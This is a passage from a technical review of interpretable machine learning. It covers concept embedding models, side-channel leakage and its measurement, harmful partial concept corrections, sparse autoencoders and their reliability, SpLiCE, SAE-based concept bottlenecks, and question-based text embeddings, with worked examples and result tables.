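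In the Dot task, the concepts omit information needed to predict the label. Each input encodes two random arrows in a plane. The concepts record which side of a fixed line each arrow points to, and the label records whether the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Two arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart in three quarters of cases, so a predictor given only the true concept values can reach at most 75% accuracy. The CEM's vectors can also encode the arrows' directions. CelebA is similar, since eight facial attributes define its 256 classes but only six of those attributes serve as concepts.

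Extra numbers aren't always necessary. The Trigonometry concepts are only the signs of hidden quantities whose sizes also matter, but the graded scores apparently leak enough information about the sizes to reach 98.4% accuracy.

On CUB the concepts are complete, so the CEM's vectors probably help by compensating for concepts the model predicts wrongly. Their advantage over graded scores is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals (75.9 to 78.1 and 70.4 to 76.3) overlap slightly. All the image results come from a ResNet-34 in 2022, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the absolute accuracies.

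The two designs differed more in their response to corrected concepts than in accuracy. Correcting concepts barely changed the hybrid CBM's accuracy, presumably because its label predictor could draw most of its information from the unnamed activations. The CEM improved steadily, and on CelebA it improved far more than CBMs with plain scores. On CUB, however, most CBMs with graded scores responded better to corrections than the CEM did.

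Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also deliberately entered wrong concept values, and the CEM tolerated a few of these errors better than CBMs with plain scores. They suggest that the wrong vector still carries information about the label. This helps when an expert makes a mistake, but it also means that the predicted species can depend only weakly on the concept value the user sees.

### What a concept vector can hold

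In this design, a vector named "red wing" can carry information about things other than red wings. Suppose the label predictor's weights for species A are (1, 1). The "red wing" vector then contributes 2 to A's score for a picture of A and 0 for a picture of B, although the user sees the same explanation, "red wing: 100%", for both pictures. In an ordinary CBM, equal concept values always contribute equally to a species' score.

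Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured interpretability with a concept alignment score, which groups pictures whose vectors for a concept are close together and checks whether the pictures in a group have the same label for that concept. On CUB, the CEM got 86.1 and the CBM with graded scores got 80.8. But a network trained without any concepts got 82.1, which they attribute to concepts that occur mainly in particular species. A representation that groups birds by species can therefore do well on this test. The test also doesn't penalize a vector for containing other information.

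In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then fitted linear probes to its vectors to predict the other 84. The probes were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid CBM. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors capture meaningful properties, but it is equally good evidence that vectors named after 28 concepts contain a lot of information about 84 others.

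Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with more label information in their vectors predict the label better, but that concept accuracy doesn't correlate with label accuracy. Training the concepts harder increased the information the vectors held about other concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that a CEM's displayed scores are not enough to reconstruct its predictions.

### Rules over concept values

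One response is to use the vectors to determine how the concepts are used, but leave the vectors out of the final calculation. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) do this with the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. They argue that the individual numbers in a concept vector have no assigned meaning, so even a simple rule over those numbers would be unreadable.

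For each class $j$, DCR reads the vector of concept $i$ and decides whether the concept is relevant ($r_{ji}$, from 0 to 1) and whether it should be present or absent. It then applies the resulting rule to the concept probabilities:

$$\hat y_j = \min_i\, \max(1 - r_{ji},\; \ell_{ji}),$$

where $\ell_{ji}$ is $p_i$ if the rule wants the concept present and $1-p_i$ if it wants it absent. The minimum acts as "and", and an irrelevant concept contributes 1, which has no effect. In the paper's example, the rule for "banana" is "yellow and not round". For an object that is soft, yellow and not round, softness is irrelevant and the other two conditions hold, so the result is 1.

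DCR's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, was up to about 25% better than that of readable models, such as decision trees, that used only concept values. When adding two handwritten digits, DCR scored 97.4%, while four systems that were given the rules of addition scored 97.2% to 98.0%. It also found sensible rules, such as that a sum of 17 requires one 9 and one 8.

However, DCR uses the vectors to build a new rule for every picture. With the single concept "red wing", it can choose "A if the wing is red" for a picture of A and "B if the wing is red" for a picture of B. Each rule is readable and the model follows it, but the choice of rule decides the species, and the reason for that choice stays in the vector.

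The choice of rule can contribute a lot to accuracy. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues gave the models partly different facial attributes in training and in the test. The models that used only concept values did little better than chance, while DCR still predicted well. The researchers attribute this difference to the extra information in the vectors. They acknowledge that DCR's overall behavior may not be directly interpretable. Combining the rules from all the training examples into one formula per class only approximates that behavior.

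### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat all these designs as versions of one probabilistic model. If $c$ stands for the concept values and $z$ for the contents of the side channel,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

In a hybrid CBM, $z$ is the list of unnamed activations. In a CEM, it is the two vectors for each concept, and in DCR it is the rule. In all three, the encoder computes exactly one $c$ and one $z$ for each input, so the sum has a single term.

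To switch the side channel off, Debot and Marra replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input, such as its average over the training data. The prediction can then depend on the input only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = P\big(y_{\text{on}}(x) = y_{\text{off}}(x)\big).$$

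With the four equally common species and the concept "red wing", a model may identify all four species when the side channel is on. When the side channel is off, the model has to give one answer for red wings, say A, and one for other wings, say C. The predictions agree for A and C but not for B and D, so the SIS is 50%.

By a standard inequality, a score estimated from $n$ test cases is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 1,000 cases, this gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points. (Debot and Marra's worked example has a margin of 2 points, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

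Class balance also affects the score. If an accurate model answers "no" in 85% of cases with the side channel on and always answers "no" with it off, its SIS is 85%, even though it doesn't use the concepts.

Debot and Marra also penalize differences between the predictions with the side channel on and off during training. They vary the penalty's weight $\beta$ to produce a series of models, then plot accuracy against SIS and keep the models that no other model beats on both. These models form a curve of the available trade-offs.

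Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts (the two digits) fully determine the sum. With the penalty, models that used a neural network as the label predictor reached high accuracy on that task without using the side channel. Most models with readable label predictors were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

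As with XOR, a weighted sum of the digit concepts can't express addition, so the side channel has to supply the missing combinations. Debot and Marra conclude that predicting only from readable inputs and predicting with a readable formula are two kinds of interpretability, which can conflict. For example, a linear predictor that predicts the species from one unnamed activation has a readable formula but no readable inputs.

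On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, independence from the side channel lowers accuracy, and the designer can choose how much to give up. When predicting whether a face is young, the most accurate linear model with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. The penalty moved the large weights from unnamed activations to concepts such as gray hair. But this is the most accurate of the penalized models, so the small difference doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost without any side channel.

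The SIS also doesn't test whether the concept values encode anything besides their concepts. If the "red wing" score also encodes the species, switching off $z$ changes nothing and the SIS can be 100%. Joint training with the penalty could move information from the side channel into the concept scores, where it is harder to notice.

### The argument that some leakage is benign

Debot and Marra treat reliance on a side channel as a cost. In the 2026 defense of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it need not be one. The argument has five steps:

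1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. Machine-made vocabularies still tend to trail ordinary networks.
2. A label predictor that receives only the values of incomplete concepts cannot be as accurate as the input allows.
3. A large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, even in exchange for more interpretability.
4. Useful concept models therefore need a way for other information about the label to get through.
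5. This leakage is benign if it is sufficient and localized.

To define the last two terms, Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. With $R$ for all the residual parts together, leakage is sufficient if

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that the residual parts supply what the concepts lack about the label. It is localized if

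$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the concepts except $i$. The part that a correction changes then carries as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The first step is plausible for photographs but doesn't always hold, since the radiologists' concepts for knee X-rays did not reduce accuracy. The second follows from the accuracy ceiling for incomplete concepts. The third is a judgment about what users need. Espinosa Zarlenga supports it with studies in which people put accuracy first, but someone who has to justify a decision may not share that preference. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues, accepts only part of the argument. It says that controlled leakage about the label can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

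To make leakage sufficient, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the label loss after replacing every concept with its true value. If the corrections leave $R$ alone, the label predictor then receives $C$ and $R$, and the lowest loss it can reach is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so it can lower this loss only by putting more of the missing information into $R$. A CEM's random interventions have a similar effect.

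There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. In one test, an ordinary network received corrections at 22 chosen neurons during training but no concept loss. After training, those neurons predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

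The main experiment is the earlier comparison on 22 bird concepts. The model with 500 unnamed activations is a hybrid CBM trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, and the model with little leakage is the independent CBM.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (different random seed) |

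For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many the two models shared. A hybrid CBM without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared an average of only 2.01 of the five. The new loss also made the hybrid CBM respond well to corrections, and similar patterns appeared on four other datasets.

### Whether these measures settle interpretability

The accuracy gain is large, and the result shows that corrections can still be useful despite leakage. The other two measures are weaker evidence of whether a reader can understand the predictions. Concept ROC-AUC measures only the concept scores, so it would stay the same even if the label predictor ignored them.

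The overlap does concern the label predictor, but it ignores every weight below the top five. Suppose five concepts have weights of 1, 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.2, and all vary equally and independently. The top five weights all belong to concepts, yet the unnamed activations account for $500 \times 0.2^2 = 20$ of the 25 units of variance in the score, or 80%.

The accuracies imply that the hybrid CBM relies heavily on its side channel. On at least 25.7% of the pictures, it identifies the right species while the independent CBM predicts a wrong one from the 22 concepts. Debot and Marra's score would measure this reliance directly. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its information from the side channel.

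Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that these measures are proxies and uses them to challenge critics to give a testable definition under which leakage makes a model less interpretable. One candidate is the user-dependent definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, under which a model is interpretable if users who receive the features in their own terms reach the model's answer. Someone who knows the 22 concept values and their weights can reproduce the independent CBM's prediction, but not the hybrid's.

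A non-leaky model's predictions follow entirely from its concepts, no matter how often the model is wrong. If the concepts are incomplete, they fail to explain the bird's true species. This contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's reply that incomplete concepts can't fully explain even a non-leaky model's predictions.

The defense is stronger as practical advice. A hybrid CBM gives a partial explanation in the same vocabulary and is right much more often. It is the better model for a birdwatcher who wants the species and some supporting reasons, but the wrong one for someone who has to verify that a decision rests only on the stated reasons.

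### When correcting some concepts does harm

Corrections were the best evidence for benign leakage, but $L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which a person corrects every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined what happens when people correct only some of the concepts. They call a correction harmful if it raises the average label loss.

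They first prove that sufficiency and localization don't rule out harm. In a version of their example, a red wing adds 1 to the label and a long beak adds 10, but only "red wing" is a named concept. The side channel stores whether the model's "red wing" value differs from the true value for "long beak", and the label predictor combines this with the "red wing" value to work out whether the beak is long.

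| Bird with a red wing and a long beak (true label 11) | "Red wing" | Side channel | Inferred beak | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | No (wrong) | Differs | Long | 10 |
| After the correction | Yes | Differs | Short | 1 |

The correction is accurate, but it makes the side channel's content misleading. If the model misjudges the wing in 1% of cases, correcting those misjudgments raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localization holds exactly in this example, and the side channel lacks only 0.08 of the 1 bit it should supply about the beak. Verghese and colleagues can bring the example arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while the harm grows without limit, by making misjudgments rarer and the beak more important.

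The proof shows that benign leakage, as defined, doesn't guarantee useful corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that it is necessary for them but not sufficient, because they also depend on the label predictor. The proof doesn't count against $L_{\text{int}}$, which would heavily penalize this particular model.

To test the training method on CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each set, with 32 unnamed activations. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019 in models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ but raised it by 0.0198 in models trained without it. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point before the last correction. Corrections did more harm when the concepts left more of the label unexplained.

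To reduce it, they add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$. Training samples the sets $S$ and the next concept $i$ at random. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so the model can't satisfy it by making the scores less accurate.

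| Training | Species accuracy | Orders with a harmful step | Largest rise in loss, average over concept sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{int}}$ | 78.21% | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ | 78.11% | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

The 91.2% overstates the problem, because it counts any rise above 0.00000001 as harm. A rise of 0.0054 means that the model's probability for the correct species falls by about half a percent of its value, in the geometric average over the test pictures. Some of the corrections may also be wrong, since the "true" values are crowdworkers' labels. But an average over 2,374 pictures can hide large changes in individual ones, which matter to a person correcting a concept in a single picture.

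## Sparse codes and embeddings made of answerable questions

Concept vectors and side channels keep a model accurate by leaving part of the encoding unnamed. The alternative is to rewrite all of an already accurate representation in features people can name. A sparse code writes the representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A question-based embedding replaces it with answers to yes-or-no questions.

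### Encoding, naming and decoding one vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the latent representation $h$ of a network that has finished training. It computes a code $z$, usually with many more entries than $h$, and reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary feature. Training minimizes the average of

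$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge on active features, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero.

The earlier example of superposition had three features in two neurons. Suppose the features are "red wing", "long beak" and "webbed feet", with directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). Suppose also that an SAE has found these directions and uses them as its encoder weights, with no added constants. A bird with a red wing and a long beak has $h$ = (½, 0.87).

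1. Encoding: the three weighted sums are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the last one to zero, so the code is (½, ½, 0).
2. Naming: a person or a language model compares pictures that strongly activate a feature with pictures that don't, and proposes a name. The code now reads "red wing ½, long beak ½".
3. Decoding: ½ (1, 0) + ½ (−½, 0.87) = (¼, 0.43).

The right two features are active, but the reconstruction is only half as long as the original, which leaves a quarter of its squared length unexplained. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the reconstruction of this bird, but it would give a strength of 2 to a bird with only a red wing. As with the linear probes, no choice of weights works for every bird.

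The sparsity penalty itself makes every active feature come out too weak. If $h$ is exactly $s$ times a unit vector, the loss $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$ rather than at $z = s$. TopK, a common variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code.

Researchers tried sparse codes on words long before applying them to large language models. Non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), from 2012, factored a table of word statistics into non-negative features, most of them zero for any one word. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes SPINE, a 2018 method that used an autoencoder to convert existing word vectors such as GloVe into readable ones. Both methods give a word the same vector in every context, so "bank" has the same code whether it refers to a river or to money.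 An SAE on a language model avoids this problem because $h$ already depends on the context.

### The residual and the missing robins

The part of $h$ that the dictionary misses, $h - \hat h$, can matter more than its size suggests. To find out, researchers put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, run the rest of the network and measure how much of its performance survives:

$$1 - \frac{L(\hat h) - L(h)}{L(0) - L(h)},$$

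where $L$ is the network's loss and $L(0)$ is its loss when zeros replace the representation. Suppose a language model's loss is 2.0 with $h$, 2.4 with $\hat h$ and 10 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 95%, which sounds excellent. But a rise of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct next word falls by about a third, in the geometric average. The zeros make the comparison easy. Adding the residual back restores the original output exactly, at the price of another unnamed side channel.

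Sparsity can also distort the features. Suppose "bird" and "robin" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a robin contains both at strength 1. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the picture equally well with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The lower penalty therefore pushes the SAE toward storing "robin, which is a bird" as one feature and leaving "bird" at zero for robins. This is called absorption, and a person who uses the "bird" feature to find birds will miss every robin. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so "bird" might become "robin", "duck" and "owl". Barez and colleagues also list dead features, which never activate, and duplicates.

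Dictionaries can differ between training runs too, even when only the random starting weights change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features. If two equally good dictionaries split the same representation into different features, it's hard to claim that either set is the one the network itself uses.

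Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think the instability has been overstated. They assume that $h$ is exactly a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions and that the data contain a rich enough set of combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. For example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, "no sidewalk", to describe a tree alone. They also prove that, with suitable sparsity and well-behaved data, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common atoms, and a larger one adds rarer ones.

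This predicts that many features should reappear when the dictionary size changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in the roughly 4,000-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, and mostly none. Some broad features that had split in medium-sized dictionaries reappeared in the largest ones.

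Arbitrary dictionaries would be much less stable than this. Still, 30% of the features in a small dictionary have no lasting counterpart, and a user cannot identify them from one dictionary alone. The theorem also assumes a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and training may not find such a dictionary.

### Tests against random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested which features SAE training finds, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

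When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

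This representation is crowded. The worst-case bound for linear probes, ignoring constants, is about 680 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be recovered. The other three types achieved fairly good reconstruction with the wrong dictionary, so explained variance isn't enough to establish that a dictionary is right.

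Nobody knows the true features of real representations, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder's weights, and a third kept each decoder direction's cosine with its random starting point above 0.8. They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on representations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with each SAE encoding 2,304 numbers as 73,728 features.

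| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Prediction of concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random, because training still has a lot of room to adapt its directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even so, a feature that stays this close to a random direction seems unlikely to represent a concept the network itself uses, and the usual scores barely separate such features from fully trained ones.

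### Tests against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should do well where an ordinary probe struggles, such as when training data is scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines, which included logistic regression, used the original representation.

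The SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. On average, they didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. An earlier positive result came from combining features across all the words of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine words properly.

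A feature's description may not match what the feature detects. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing). The AUC dropped to 0.64 on text translated into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was about names of researchers and scientific authors.

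Another encouraging result came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of which seemed to be mislabeled. Where a panel of three language models disagreed with the labels, a single SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression, though both had learned from the faulty labels. A single feature has less freedom to fit mistakes. The SAE wasn't needed to discover that the dataset had bad labels, however, because logistic regression could also reveal this.

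Results outside language are similar. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that task. The information may still be present in the code as a whole. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that, for two of three image models, probes on complete SAE codes mostly exceeded 90% accuracy at distinguishing 100 kinds of object. But a probe over thousands of features is no easier to interpret than one over the original numbers.

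### Writing an image as a sum of words

An SAE has to learn its dictionary and find names for it afterwards. SpLiCE starts with the names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from captions of the kind CLIP learns from, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each into a vector. With these vectors as the columns of $C$ and CLIP's image vector as $h$, SpLiCE solves

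$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - h\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j.$$

This is the SAE objective, except that the dictionary is fixed and a separate optimization for each image replaces the encoder. Weights can't be negative, because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so the method first subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors.

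An image typically gets 5 to 20 words. Adding these up over a dataset can expose patterns nobody labeled. In CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the 600 pictures in that class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

The sums reconstruct CLIP's vectors poorly, often no better than a dictionary of random directions. But they keep much of the information needed to name objects, and they clearly beat random dictionaries at that task. On photographs of celebrities, replacing CLIP's vectors with the sums lowered accuracy without further training from 98% to 97% for recognizing gender and from 91% to 88% for recognizing glasses. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero then reduced glasses recognition to 69%, but gender recognition only to 96%. Bhalla and colleagues suggest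 that what the sums fail to capture is mostly unrelated to the image's meaning.

Accuracy dropped more on ImageNet, where many classes are animal breeds and species that one or two words can't describe. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly, but the explanation can then be just the class name, as in a concept bottleneck with one concept per class.

A word's absence from a sparse code doesn't mean the concept is absent, either. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", but not plain "dog", which would add little to those phrases. Similarly, a "robin" feature in an SAE can keep the "bird" feature from activating.

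### Concept bottlenecks from SAE features

Someone who wants a classifier can use sparse features to choose the concepts and then train a concept bottleneck on them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* calls its version M-CBM:

1. Train an SAE on the representation of an accurate image classifier and discard features that rarely activate.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activate a feature and ten that don't, half of them chosen to look similar, and ask for a name.
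3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 pictures.
4. Train a new concept layer on those labels, followed by a label predictor with few non-zero weights.

The researchers treat each SAE feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they train a new detector for the named concept. The label predictor doesn't receive the SAE's own activations.

They compare models at an equal number of contributing concepts, which is the average number needed to cover 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class. The table shows accuracy in percent at 5 contributing concepts. DN-CBM also uses an SAE, but only on CLIP, and names each feature after the nearest text vector. The version of VLG-CBM used here labels every concept in every picture, which removes the class information that leaked into the original version's labels.

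| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free CBM | DN-CBM | VLG-CBM | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.7 | 58.1 | 48.1 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.4 | 61.4 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 60.2 | too costly | 72.2 |

M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points compared with the ordinary network, much less than the other bottlenecks lose. Choosing concepts the network has already learned seems to work better than generating them with a language model. For skin lesions, some of the generated concepts, such as "warm to the touch", weren't visual.

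The comparison holds only for short explanations. On CUB, M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when 3 to 5 concepts contributed. With 10 or more, random words did about as well, so leakage could account for the accuracy at that length. M-CBM's concept scores agreed well with labels on new pictures (an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM), but GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for M-CBM, and each model was tested only on its own list of concepts.

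### Choosing the questions

For text, a readable feature can be the answer to a question. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, introduced QA-Emb, an embedding made of a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, recorded as ones and zeros. One coordinate might be the answer to "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Building the embedding means choosing the questions, and no weights need training until someone fits a predictor on top.

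Benara and colleagues wanted to predict brain activity, measured by fMRI, in three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. They got 674 questions from GPT-4 using six prompts that described the task, asked for relevant properties of sentences or included examples from the stories. They then removed questions that added little, using a regression that pushes weights to zero.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 5% higher than with BERT, an opaque language model from 2018, and 7% lower than with the best of several LLaMA models. For one participant, a list of 29 questions, which a neuroscientist can read in a minute, predicted activity better than an older readable encoding with 985 features (0.122 against 0.118).

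A general-purpose embedding has no single task to guide the choice of questions. CQG-MBQA, the method of Sun and colleagues, first uses an opaque embedding to group a large collection of texts into clusters. For each cluster, it gives a language model some texts from that cluster, some from neighboring clusters and some from elsewhere, and asks for questions whose answer is "yes" only for texts from that cluster. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks, rays, giraffes and deer, whereas the answer to "Does it live in water?" is also "yes" for sharks and rays, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also "yes" for giraffes and deer.

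The method then tests each question on new texts and scores it by the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. If 4 of 5 texts inside get a "yes" and 1 of 5 texts outside does, the score is 0.6. Among questions that mean nearly the same thing, it keeps the one with the highest score.

### What a similarity score says

Search engines and clustering programs compare texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. With ones and zeros, this is

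$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\text{questions with "yes" for both}}{\sqrt{n_A\, n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the "yes" answers for each text. If one text has 900, the other 1,600 and they share 600, the similarity is 600/1,200 = 0.5, and the 600 shared questions are a complete explanation of that number.

Two texts also share far too many "yes" answers to read. The average was 449 in Sun and colleagues' similarity tests, and 1,467 when the questions were written in the style of QA-Emb, without the contrast between clusters.

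Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, shorten the list by arranging questions in levels. They split clusters into smaller clusters and write questions at each level, giving 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. The embedding can use the specific questions while the explanation replaces each one with a broader "parent" question from the level above. This leaves the similarity score unchanged, and the reader sees fewer questions because several specific ones often share a parent.

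Replacing a specific question with a broader one is not always accurate. For many pairs of levels, an automatic system judged that a little over two thirds of the specific questions logically imply their broader ones. In one published example, whether a text concerns "health or medical conditions" becomes whether it discusses "physical or anatomical concepts", which is a different question.

The original answers can be doubtful as well. In the same example, the model answers "yes" when asked whether two texts are likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, though one is a seven-word search query about low blood pressure and the other is informal health advice. Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text is expensive, so both CQG-MBQA and its hierarchical successor train a small classifier for each question to predict the language model's answer from an opaque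 embedding. Each answer is therefore the output of a probe and can reflect anything that tends to accompany a "yes". Sun and colleagues report that their classifiers match the language model's answers 96% of the time, but when most answers are "no", agreement can be that high even if many of the "yes" answers are wrong.

The setting that gives the best benchmark results makes this worse. Oda and colleagues found that performance peaks when every probability above about 0.3 is counted as a "yes". Many of those answers have a probability below 0.5, so "no" was more likely. A higher threshold shortens the explanations and probably makes them more believable, but it lowers performance.

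### Scores against opaque embeddings

The table, from Oda and colleagues, uses a threshold of 0.5. Similarity is the rank correlation with human ratings, clustering measures how well groups match known topics, and retrieval scores are higher when relevant documents appear among the top ten results. A perfect score on each is 100.

| Embedding | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
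| GloVe (opaque) | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Sentence-BERT, newer version (opaque) | 80.0 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| OpenAI (opaque) | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| AnglE (opaque) | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| QA-Emb-style questions | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchical, 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchical, 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |

On similarity and clustering, the contrastive questions score close to Sentence-BERT. AnglE is the fairer comparison, because the hierarchical model computes its answers from an embedding in the AnglE family. Converting that embedding into answers lowers scores by about 7 points on similarity, 4 on clustering and 25 on retrieval. The scores for the opaque embeddings date from 2024, so the gap to the best embeddings of late 2026 is probably larger.

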